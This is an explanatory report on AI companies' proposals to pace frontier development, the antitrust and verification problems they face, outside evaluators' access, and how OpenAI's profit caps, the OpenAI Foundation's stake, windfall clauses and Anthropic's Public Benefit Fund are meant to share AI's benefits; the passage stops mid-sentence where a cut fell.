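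Hours later, on November 30, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Greg Brockman. They called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and these limits could loosen as safety techniques improve. They also proposed a series of capability thresholds that a developer could pass only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. At the first threshold, developers would have to show that they can monitor their models.

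To set the thresholds, OpenAI favours perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a passage has *N* tokens (words or fragments of words), and the model gave probability *p*ᵢ to the token that actually came *i*-th, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and lower scores are better. The score depends on how a model divides up text. If a second model predicts the same passage equally well overall but divides it into half as many tokens, its perplexity is 64.

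Developers could correct for this by measuring per character, but they would still have to agree on the text. OpenAI used its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify its figures, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore make its model considerably more capable without approaching a threshold, unless the other tests detected the improvement.

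| Statement | Promised whatever rivals do | Dependent on others |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September 2026 | Access for embedded evaluators | Common standards and limits on the rate of progress |
| Altman, September 2026 | Access for embedded evaluators; safety cases before major training runs | International coordination, for which he wants government help |
| Nadella, September 2026 | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
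| Anthropic's prospectus, October 2026 | Access for embedded evaluators | The rest of pacing |
| OpenAI, November 30, 2026 | Never to build superintelligence in a way that surrenders human control | Capability thresholds shared by the leading developers |

None of the three companies has written these promises into its certificate of incorporation, and OpenAI has not added its own to the Charter. Amodei said only that Anthropic hoped to formalise its voluntary steps over time.

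### Why companies attach the condition

A company that slows down alone falls behind while its rivals continue, and much of the danger remains. OpenAI made this argument in its November essay, citing a pause in September that it said had come "at a real competitive cost". It did not know whether other developers were working to comparable standards.

The payoffs that Askell and colleagues used show how a condition can make it less risky to promise to slow down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies get 4 each if both slow down and 1 each if both race. A company that slows down alone gets 0, and one that races alone gets 3. Slowing down is then the better choice only if the other company has more than a one in two chance of doing the same. If a company can quickly see that its rival is still racing and speed up again, slowing down alone harms it less, so suppose that payoff rises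 from 0 to 0.8. Slowing down is now the better choice if the chance that the rival will also slow down is above one in six.

If racing alone gives a company 5, more than it gets when both slow down, no level of trust is enough by itself. But if each company would resume racing as soon as it caught the other doing so, neither could race alone for long. In practice they would be choosing between slowing down together, for 4 each, and racing together, for 1 each.

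Because no company has to go first, they can all wait for the others, keep their promises and continue to race. The newsletter Memorandum observed that every participant in every arms race has given the same explanation for why it could not stop. OpenAI suggested a collective speed limit in 2023, and three and a half years later the companies were still discussing how one might work.

A condition that covers the whole industry is also hard to meet, because the least willing company in effect has a veto. If a company will slow down only when all four of its rivals do, and each rival independently has an 80 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that all four agree is about 41 percent. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, Amodei proposes regulating all the leading American developers, including those "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". That would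 solve the problem within the United States if Congress acted, but until it did, the companies would be waiting for Congress as well as for one another.

Amodei also thinks a company can influence others by going first. He tells new recruits to let the employers they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says other companies then become much more interested in those practices. Going first worked with embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to them on its own, OpenAI followed the same day, and both had agreements with evaluators by mid-November. But hosting evaluators harms a company much less than falling behind does, so their quick spread is limited evidence that rivals would copy a slowdown.

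The problem is harder between countries. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a commentary in The New Indian Express, describes a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one outcome, both sides would prefer to pause, but each fears that the other would exploit its pause. In another, the leader pauses and the trailing side sprints to catch up. The commentary places Amodei's plan in the second situation because he wants the United States to slow down while restricting China's supply of chips. In the model, the trailing side stops sprinting if it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not if it has fewer chips.

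The same commentary expresses doubt that anyone could verify a speed limit on AI development. The 1963 test-ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance, and later arms agreements limited missiles that satellites could count. From outside, a data centre training a new model looks the same as one answering users' questions. Amodei describes embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any promise to slow down. That is a good reason to begin with them, although they can help only at companies that let them in.

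### Competition law

Companies that want to slow down together also have to consider the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or simply restricting output, as illegal regardless of their effects. They judge other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm to it.

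The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a pacing agreement as a restriction on output, in which case a safety argument is unlikely to justify it. The rule of reason may not help much either, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it could ban competitive bidding because cheap work would endanger the public. The firm advises that companies would face less legal risk if they invested jointly in safety research and each set its own timetable. An existing statute gives some protection to joint research, but probably not to an agreement meant to slow development.

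Amodei expected this problem and wrote that government mediation would help, or at least "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Altman replied two days later that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to begin. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

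On September 18, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI business, SpaceXAI, in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, which would make their subscriptions less valuable. They want triple damages and an injunction on behalf of paying subscribers nationwide. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs built their case almost entirely from public statements, without leaked emails or minutes, and do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the risk, and Altman's decision not to wait as proof of intent.

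To win, the plaintiffs must prove an agreement, and chief executives' praise for the same essay is weak evidence of one. Altman mostly described measures that OpenAI could take alone, and Musk doubted that research would slow at all. But Musk's alternative, keeping finished capabilities from the public, is close to the injury the subscribers allege. If the weeks of private talks covered timetables, they could matter more than the essays.

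Altman and Amodei may both be right about the need for an exemption, because they seem to have had different things in mind. A company can write a safety case or admit an auditor without anyone's permission, and developers can probably discuss testing methods with little legal risk. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. An agreed limit on the rate of progress carries much more legal risk, and it is the part of Amodei's plan that depends most on other companies.

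Uncertainty about the law can deter companies from working together even where the law would allow it. Anthropic has asked regulators which kinds of safety coordination are lawful. The federal antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2024 and opened an inquiry on the subject in February 2026. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, told them that the test should be whether a collaboration is likely to harm consumers, for instance by restricting output or suppressing innovation. Even under that fairly permissive test, a deliberate slowdown could be challenged.

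A waiver also has opponents in Washington. Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies have asked whether it would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. The American Conservative argues that the accompanying regulation would create a cartel, because only established companies could afford to comply. This suspicion is reasonable for a broad exemption, but less so for one that covered only named safety topics, with a government official present and minutes kept, since competitors would find it harder to use such meetings to divide up a market.

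### Cooperation already under way

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum supports safety research and works on common practices for testing models. In 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Membership is voluntary, and the agreement does not limit how fast members develop AI. Warning a rival about a security flaw carries little legal risk, because it does not restrict what either company sells.

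On September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, together with Brockman for OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Nadella attended the meeting but did not sign. The signatories agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board. They also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Donald Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reported. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it does not set up a common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose who examines it and how.

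The White House's involvement does not make a slowdown lawful either. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not defend a price-fixing scheme by showing that government officials had known of it and tacitly approved.

In October, Anthropic gave access to its first embedded evaluators, six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. They received company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR may publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories. METR can then say publicly whether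 it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

Other evaluators have weaker rights than METR, which is alone in the highest of three tiers Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to redactions. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier and needs approval to publish. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic named freedom to publish as one of four conditions for evaluating the most advanced models, along with expertise, independence and sufficient access. SecureBio's arrangement does not yet meet that condition, although Anthropic has said it will consider extending SecureBio's rights.

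OpenAI announced its own terms in mid-November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a defined scope of work. The four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Before either company announced terms, Reuters reported that both were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

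Those secrets are a particular problem for a promise to slow down. A rival would want to know how much computing power a company was using and what it was training, and Anthropic treats both as commercially sensitive. An evaluator might be able to confirm that a company was keeping to an agreed limit without publishing the figures, but only if the company let the evaluator see them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz finds that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has delivered the full employee-like access it promised, partly because each has intellectual property to protect.

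The companies also choose their own evaluators. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative objects that part of METR's funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei. The magazine also reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture $1 billion over five years, and that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is another of Anthropic's evaluators. If that figure is right, Accenture has more to lose than METR from publishing something Anthropic dislikes.

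Amodei and Anthropic compare embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank examiners have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can publish its findings, which may embarrass a company into acting, but it cannot fine Anthropic or order it to stop a training run.

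## OpenAI's profit cap and the share that replaced it

OpenAI wrote most of its promises to cooperate without any mechanism for keeping them, but it went further with its promise to share the benefits of AGI. The OpenAI Charter, under "Broadly distributed benefits", commits the company to using any influence it gains over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all. The company also expected to need a great deal of money, and promised to minimise conflicts of interest among its staff and stakeholders that could compromise that benefit.

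OpenAI named no sum, share or recipient in the Charter. A year later it put terms into its agreements with investors and Microsoft that gave its promise to share benefits some financial and legal substance. By April 2026 it had replaced or dropped all of those terms.

### Caps on what investors could earn

When OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019, it capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Everything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. An investor who put in $10 million could earn up to $1 billion, and if the investment grew to $3 billion, the nonprofit would receive the other $2 billion. According to the newsletter Obsolete, Greg Brockman wrote that a successful OpenAI would be worth many times as much as the largest companies of the day, and that nearly all of this wealth would go back to the world.

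OpenAI said in 2019 that it expected to cap later investors' returns at lower multiples. It has kept the terms secret, but a few details have come out. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a report by The Information on documents that OpenAI gave its investors. According to those documents, OpenAI's earliest backers, including Microsoft, could earn at most about $100 billion.

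The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI had changed its terms so that the caps would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. At that rate a cap doubles in about four years and is 15 times as high after 15 years. If an investment grew more slowly than its cap, it might never reach the cap, and the nonprofit would then get nothing from that investment.

### The reservation of AGI for the nonprofit

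The caps determined who would receive the money, and OpenAI dealt with control of the technology separately, by excluding AGI from Microsoft's licence. It stated that "AGI technologies are explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", a commitment that Not For Private Gain attributes to Altman's 2023 testimony to the US Senate. The nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI.

The definition of AGI therefore mattered a great deal, and the Charter's is too loose for a contract worth billions of dollars. According to the report that Willison quotes, the two companies agreed on a financial test in 2023. OpenAI would have AGI once its systems were able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors could receive, the same $100 billion. Microsoft would keep its licence until then, even if the systems had long outperformed humans at most work. A very profitable product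 that fell well short of the Charter's definition could also have ended the licence.

Under the terms OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in October 2025, reaching AGI would still affect Microsoft's rights, but much less than before. An independent expert panel would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. Microsoft would then lose its exclusive rights, along with its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030. But it could use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI, so the nonprofit could no longer keep AGI from Microsoft.

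OpenAI and Microsoft said in February 2026 that their agreement's definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged. Two months later they amended the agreement again. OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and that OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* both concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied.

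This amendment lets OpenAI sell its products through any cloud provider. The revenue payments to Microsoft also have an upper limit, but it doesn't replace the profit cap, because it restricts what Microsoft collects as a business partner, not what it earns as a shareholder, and any money saved stays in OpenAI's business.

The OpenAI Foundation still appoints the directors of OpenAI Group and can block a model's release on safety grounds, but it has no other special right to decide what happens to AGI. Not For Private Gain called this "a poignant loss", though it accepted that such a right would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's plans to sell shares to the public.

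### The stake and the warrant

In the October 2025 reorganisation, OpenAI gave all its owners ordinary stock without caps. The Foundation received 26 percent of OpenAI Group, worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft had roughly 27 percent, and other investors and current and former employees had the remaining 47 percent. In 2023 the nonprofit reportedly owned about 2 percent, but it was also entitled to all profits above the caps. Early in 2025, press reports put the nonprofit's proposed compensation at about $30 billion.

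The Foundation also received a warrant, which is a right to acquire shares later on terms set in advance. It will receive shares if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold when the warrant expires after 15 years, in 2040, and the number of shares increases the further the price is above that level. OpenAI calls the possible gain "significant additional equity" but has not published the number of shares.

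To rise tenfold in 15 years, the share price must grow by an average of 16.6 percent a year. The value of the Foundation's stake implied that the company was worth $500 billion in October 2025, so a tenfold rise would take it to $5 trillion. If OpenAI issued more shares along the way, the company would have to be worth even more for the price of each share to rise tenfold. At a valuation of $5 trillion, the Foundation could receive shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars, according to a report by The Information that Obsolete cites.

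A tax filing obtained by The New York Times gives the first official figures. According to an extract in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), the Foundation held about $140.2 billion in equity and rights to a further $26.8 billion in shares at the end of 2025. Those rights are presumably the warrant, which would make up about a sixth of the Foundation's assets. The $167 billion total exceeded the net assets of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation.

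The Foundation's percentage has since fallen because OpenAI has sold new shares. In March 2026 it raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain calculated that if all the money went into new shares, the Foundation was left with 22.3 percent, worth about $190 billion. In November, bdnews24 reported that OpenAI had closed the first part of another round (*OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*, 2026). The total reached $15 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, which cites CNBC.

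On the same assumption, the Foundation now owns about 22 percent of the company, a stake worth roughly $275 billion. The true percentage is probably a little lower because OpenAI also pays its staff partly in shares, which cost it $2.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

### An illustration of what the nonprofit gave up

Because the caps are secret, outsiders cannot calculate what the nonprofit lost or gained, but an example with an invented figure can show what the answer depends on. Suppose all the caps add up to $1 trillion, and let *V* be the total value OpenAI produces for its owners, in trillions of dollars. The example leaves out the difference between profits paid out over many years and the price of shares today.

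Under the old terms, the nonprofit receives *V* − 1 if *V* is more than 1, and otherwise nothing. Under the new terms, it receives 0.26*V*. The two amounts are equal when 0.74*V* = 1, or when *V* is about $1.35 trillion.

| Total value | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Nonprofit's share with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | Nothing | $0.13 trillion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $0.26 trillion |
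| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

With these numbers, OpenAI's latest valuation is just below the point at which the old terms become better. The warrant would narrow the gap at higher valuations, but probably not by much. At $5 trillion the gap is $2.7 trillion, and the reported value of the warrant is hundreds of billions of dollars. At $10 trillion the warrant would have to provide another $6.4 trillion, or nearly two-thirds of the company, to close the gap.

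Even a small chance of a huge success makes the old terms worth more to the nonprofit on average. If OpenAI will end up producing either $1 trillion or $10 trillion, this holds as long as the larger outcome is more than about 4 percent likely. But at 4 percent, the nonprofit would have a 96 percent chance of getting nothing under them.

Obsolete also considers an even larger success, using the economist Anton Korinek's estimates of what AGI could be worth to value OpenAI at $30.9 trillion. A 26 percent stake would then give the nonprofit about $8 trillion, while profit caps of $1 trillion would leave it almost $30 trillion.

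These comparisons change a great deal if the caps rise. If caps totalling $1 trillion grew by 20 percent a year for 15 years, they would reach about $15.4 trillion. Under the old terms, the nonprofit would then get nothing at a total value of $10 trillion, and it would do better than under the new terms only above about $20.8 trillion. New investment would also have raised the total of the caps. If OpenAI had raised March's $122 billion with a cap of five times the investment, that round would have added $610 billion. The old terms were therefore most valuable to the nonprofit if OpenAI made enormous profits soon, without raising much more money first.

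### The arguments for and against the exchange

OpenAI's case for removing the cap rests partly on its need for capital. Altman wrote in May 2025 that the caps made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many AGI companies. Investors who dislike a cap can invest in a rival without one. According to Obsolete, OpenAI also told California's attorney general that many potential investors had stayed out of recent funding rounds because of its nonprofit governance. OpenAI raised far more after the reorganisation than before it.

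Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, thought that capping returns at 100 times the investment did not really limit OpenAI's ability to raise money. His argument is persuasive for the first investors but less so for later ones, who could expect lower multiples. *Obsolete* argued that the caps matter only if OpenAI does extremely well, so investors had little reason to want them removed unless they thought this was a real possibility.

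OpenAI's argument about capital therefore implies that the more the caps deterred investors, the more valuable the nonprofit's right was when it gave it up. OpenAI can reply that a claim on enormous profits is worth little if the company cannot raise the money needed to earn them. That would justify some concession to investors, but not necessarily the removal of every cap.

The stronger argument for the share is that it can give the nonprofit money sooner. When the reorganisation closed, OpenAI said the nonprofit had a "direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". The nonprofit had started 2025 with about $14 million. Under the caps, it would have had to wait until investors had received their maximum returns, and OpenAI is far from that point. In the third quarter of 2026, the company had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion. A shareholder can sell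 shares long before a company makes a profit.

The fairness of the price is harder to defend. OpenAI says independent financial advisers advised the nonprofit's board and the directors approved the terms unanimously, but it has not published the old caps or the economics of the warrant. Not For Private Gain said it would be pleased if the new stake and the warrant were together worth about as much as the old claim, based on the financial projections OpenAI had shown investors. It thought this unlikely, and concluded that if they were worth less, the public had lost money promised to it.

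Mowshowitz called the reorganisation the greatest theft in human history, according to Obsolete. He argued that control of the business alone should have entitled the nonprofit to 20 to 40 percent of it, before counting profits above the caps. This somewhat overstates the loss, because the Foundation should not expect full payment for control it partly kept. His point about the profits above the caps does not depend on how much control is worth.

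Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the warrant rewards fast growth. The Foundation gets the extra shares only if the price has risen more than tenfold by a fixed date, so its directors could favour growth when caution would serve the public better. The coalition feared that this could bias the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee when it decides whether OpenAI may release a model.

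The size of this incentive depends on when OpenAI considers a safety pause. If the pause led to a whole year of lost growth, the share price would have to grow by 17.9 percent a year in the other 14 years, slightly more than the 16.6 percent needed over all 15. But if the price were close to the threshold in the late 2030s, a delay of a few months could determine whether the warrant paid anything.

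The old terms also gave the nonprofit a financial incentive to take risks, and a stronger one than a 26 percent stake does, because it stood to receive nothing from a moderately successful OpenAI and nearly everything from an extraordinarily successful one. But the caps weakened that incentive for investors, who would gain nothing more after reaching them. The old arrangement also had no deadline, and it let the nonprofit keep AGI off the market if selling it was unwise.

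### What the Foundation has paid out

The nonprofit gave away little before the reorganisation. Its spending fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, when the for-profit arm took over most of the work, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In 2024 it gave $7.6 million in grants and received $4,433 in contributions. The grants included $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on controlling superhuman AI, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026).

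In October 2025 the Foundation committed $25 billion, with no timetable, to health and to technical work on "AI resilience", which means reducing AI's risks and helping society withstand them. Its grants for 2025 totalled about $41 million, nearly all from a fund for American community organisations. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) described the fund's awards to 208 groups as OpenAI's largest outside philanthropic commitment up to then.

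On March 24, 2026, the Foundation pledged to give at least $1 billion over the following year, and it added jobs and the economy to its priorities. Two of its later announcements give an idea of where the money goes:

- In September it supported more than $125 million in grants for scientific datasets, described by Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*. One project will test whether AI can predict how the body absorbs potential drugs.
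- In October it awarded $50 million to 163 American nonprofits that provide community services, arts and local journalism. They can use any company's AI tools, or none, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026).

By early December the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome (2026). It has met its March pledge early if approvals count, but payments alone still fall short.

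A billion dollars is less than half a percent of what the Foundation's stake is now worth. At a billion dollars a year, the $25 billion would take 25 years to spend. Not For Private Gain pointed out that American law requires private foundations to spend about 5 percent of their assets each year. The OpenAI Foundation is a different kind of charity, so the rule does not apply to it, but 5 percent of its assets at the end of 2025 would have been more than $8 billion.

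OpenAI justified the exchange by saying that the nonprofit would have money before AGI arrived. Altman said in an August interview that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he is right, almost all of the money will still be unspent then. New foundations often start slowly, though, and this one made its first full-time hires only in March. Grants made in a hurry can also be wasted.

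The Foundation could also spend its money in ways that mainly help OpenAI. Not For Private Gain warned that the Foundation might avoid funding research that could expose dangers in OpenAI's models, or might pay for job training that teaches people to use ChatGPT. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute from their businesses, so the Foundation may have paid for something that OpenAI Group would otherwise have funded.

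A much larger sum could depend on OpenAI's talks with the US government. *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026) reported that in July OpenAI was discussing a plan for leading American AI companies to each put 5 percent of their equity into a public fund. The plan was modeled on Alaska's state fund, which invests oil money and pays dividends. Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI had not said whether it would issue new shares or transfer existing ones, possibly the Foundation's. If OpenAI issued new shares, every owner's stake would shrink slightly, and the Foundation would be left with about 21 percent. If the Foundation supplied all the shares, it would be left with about 17 percent, and OpenAI's other investors would give up nothing.

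## Windfall clauses and Anthropic's pledge of shares

OpenAI wrote its profit cap into agreements with its own investors, and removed it when it wanted to raise more money. A windfall clause would be harder to drop, because the company makes a binding promise to an outside body to give away a rising share of its profits if they become extremely large.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom first proposed the windfall clause, according to EA Forum's *Windfall Clause*. Researchers at the University of Oxford then developed the idea in a short paper, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), and a longer report of the same name (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020). OpenAI helped fund the longer report, whose lead author, Cullen O'Keefe, gave an OpenAI email address.

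### The rising schedule

As a rough threshold for a windfall, O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford suggested annual pre-tax profits of at least 1 percent of the world's economic output. World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year, so a company would need to make more than $1 trillion in profit in a year, which no company has ever done.

Their schedule works like an income tax, with a higher rate on each further slice of profit:

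| Slice of annual profit, as a share of world output | Share of that slice the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In O'Keefe and colleagues' example, a company makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 percent on the next $2,412 billion ($24.12 billion), and 20 percent on the remaining $2,320 billion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, a little under a tenth of its profit.

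Because the higher rates apply only to the higher slices of profit, the company always gains by earning more, and even at the top rate it keeps half of every extra dollar. An investor who had reached OpenAI's old cap would have kept nothing further. The small payments due while profits are below 1 percent of world output are meant to show that the company intends to comply, and to test the arrangement before the payments become very large.

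### Why a company might sign before it is rich

The main reason is that a promise costs little if a company makes it early. O'Keefe and colleagues assumed that a company in 2019 had a 1 percent chance of earning windfall profits by 2060 and would then owe $488 billion a year indefinitely. Using a discount rate of 10 percent a year, they estimated the expected cost of signing at about $650 million, roughly 60 percent more than Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave in cash that year. Their inputs seem to give a figure nearer $1 billion, but this hardly affects the argument. Once a company can see a windfall coming, the same promise costs hundreds of billions of dollars, and its shareholders have a strong reason to oppose it.

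The low expected cost also answers the objection that directors' duties at an ordinary American company would seem to rule out giving away half a trillion dollars. Courts judge a decision by what the directors knew when they made it, and they allow donations that might bring the company some benefit. O'Keefe and colleagues compared the clause to stock options. Facebook's 2005 grant of options to Mark Zuckerberg looks wildly excessive in hindsight, since he later gained more than $5.3 billion from them before tax, but it was reasonable in a year when one valuation put the whole company at $100 million.

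In return, the researchers expected a signatory to have better relations with its employees, customers and governments. It could also point to the clause as evidence that it meant what it said about benefiting humanity. These rewards are real but vague, and a company can get many of them from a promise that commits it to less.

### Enforcement, evasion and who spends the money

The windfall clause would be a contract between the company and a distributor, a body that receives the money and spends it or passes it on. As with any contract, the distributor could sue for payment, but the two sides could also agree to cancel it, so the public would have to rely on the distributor to refuse. A distributor would have good reason to refuse if it was independent of the company and had no other large source of income.

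The definition of profit is a weak point. O'Keefe and colleagues worried about contractual loopholes and "strategic accounting practices". If the company in their example split into two, each earning $2.5 trillion, neither would reach the 20 percent bracket, and together they would owe about $45 billion instead of $488 billion.

A company can also postpone its profits by spending heavily. Anthropic has roughly $900 billion in commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Such spending isn't evasive, but it means a developer could become one of the most valuable companies in the world long before it owed anything under a clause based on profit.

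O'Keefe and colleagues replied that careful drafting and monitoring would deal with some of the evasion. They conceded that a company might simply break its word, and that the clause alone probably could not prevent this. That is a large concession, because a company earning 2 percent of world output would have a bigger income than almost any government, and the distributor would have to beat it in court.

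Others object that governments should tax windfall profits and decide democratically how to spend them. O'Keefe and colleagues accepted that taxation might be better overall, and suggested that a clause could excuse a company if the combined burden of taxes and the clause became too high. But a company can adopt a clause voluntarily, without the political majority that a major tax reform needs. A clause could also send money abroad, while governments spend most of their taxes at home. *Democratising AI* (2023) describes the clause as a middle way, and mentions a concern that taxes may not be enough if a few AI companies earn monopoly profits.

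The researchers were less definite about who the distributor should be. They wanted a body that would spend the money effectively, answer for its decisions, have public legitimacy and be acceptable to AI developers. The last aim conflicts somewhat with the others, because a developer will probably prefer a distributor it can influence.

No major developer appears to have signed a windfall clause. OpenAI's profit cap was probably the closest thing to one. A company like Anthropic, which had operating income of $1.0 billion in the second quarter of 2026 according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), would currently owe nothing under the schedule. It would have to earn about 30 times as much before it owed anything.

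### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic has pledged shares instead of profits. On October 18, 2026, in *Investing in the public benefit*, it committed 5 percent of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board can choose to add another 2 percent for every 50 percent increase in the company's value above a set baseline. Like the OpenAI Foundation, the fund could sell shares without waiting for a windfall.

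The 5 percent came to about 847 million shares, according to *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026). They are Class N stock, which carries no vote at Anthropic, and were worth about $75 billion at the November 20 closing price of $88.91. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reported a valuation of $1.5 trillion at the offer price, which implies about 18 billion shares in total. That puts the fund's portion at 4.7 percent, presumably because Anthropic calculated the 5 percent before it sold new shares to the public.

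Anthropic has said little about who will benefit. It mentioned large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to "specific populations", and gave AI's effects on workers as an example of a problem that might need bolder measures. It ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. Reuters reported in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* that Elon Musk recommended "giving the shares directly to the public".

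The fund is a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic. Anthropic chose this form over a charity so it could switch between different kinds of giving. This is a fair reason, since American charities are restricted in whom they can pay and why. But the fund also avoids the state supervision that charities face, since a limited liability company normally answers to its owner.

Anthropic has promised shares in itself to a company it owns, so the shares stay within Anthropic until the fund sells them or gives them away. If Anthropic paid a dividend, the fund's portion would go to Anthropic's own subsidiary. Anthropic said in October that it would publish details of the fund's governance later. Independent overseers would help, but an owner can usually replace the people who run its subsidiary unless it has signed away that power.

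It is also not entirely clear whether stockholders have approved the pledge. *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, a UA.News article relaying a TechCrunch report, described the fund as having received its shares, which implies that stockholders have approved it. If Anthropic still needs a vote, its founders could probably win it alone, because they have held 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters since the listing.

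### What the growth rule could add

Anthropic did not name the baseline in October. After the listing, UA.News reported that the baseline was the offer price of $83 a share, so the board could first add shares at about $124.50.

The later steps depend on what the 50 percent applies to. If each step is 50 percent above the one before, the second comes at about $187 and the third at about $280. If each step is half of the original baseline, they come at $166 and $207.50. The gap between the two readings widens as the price rises:

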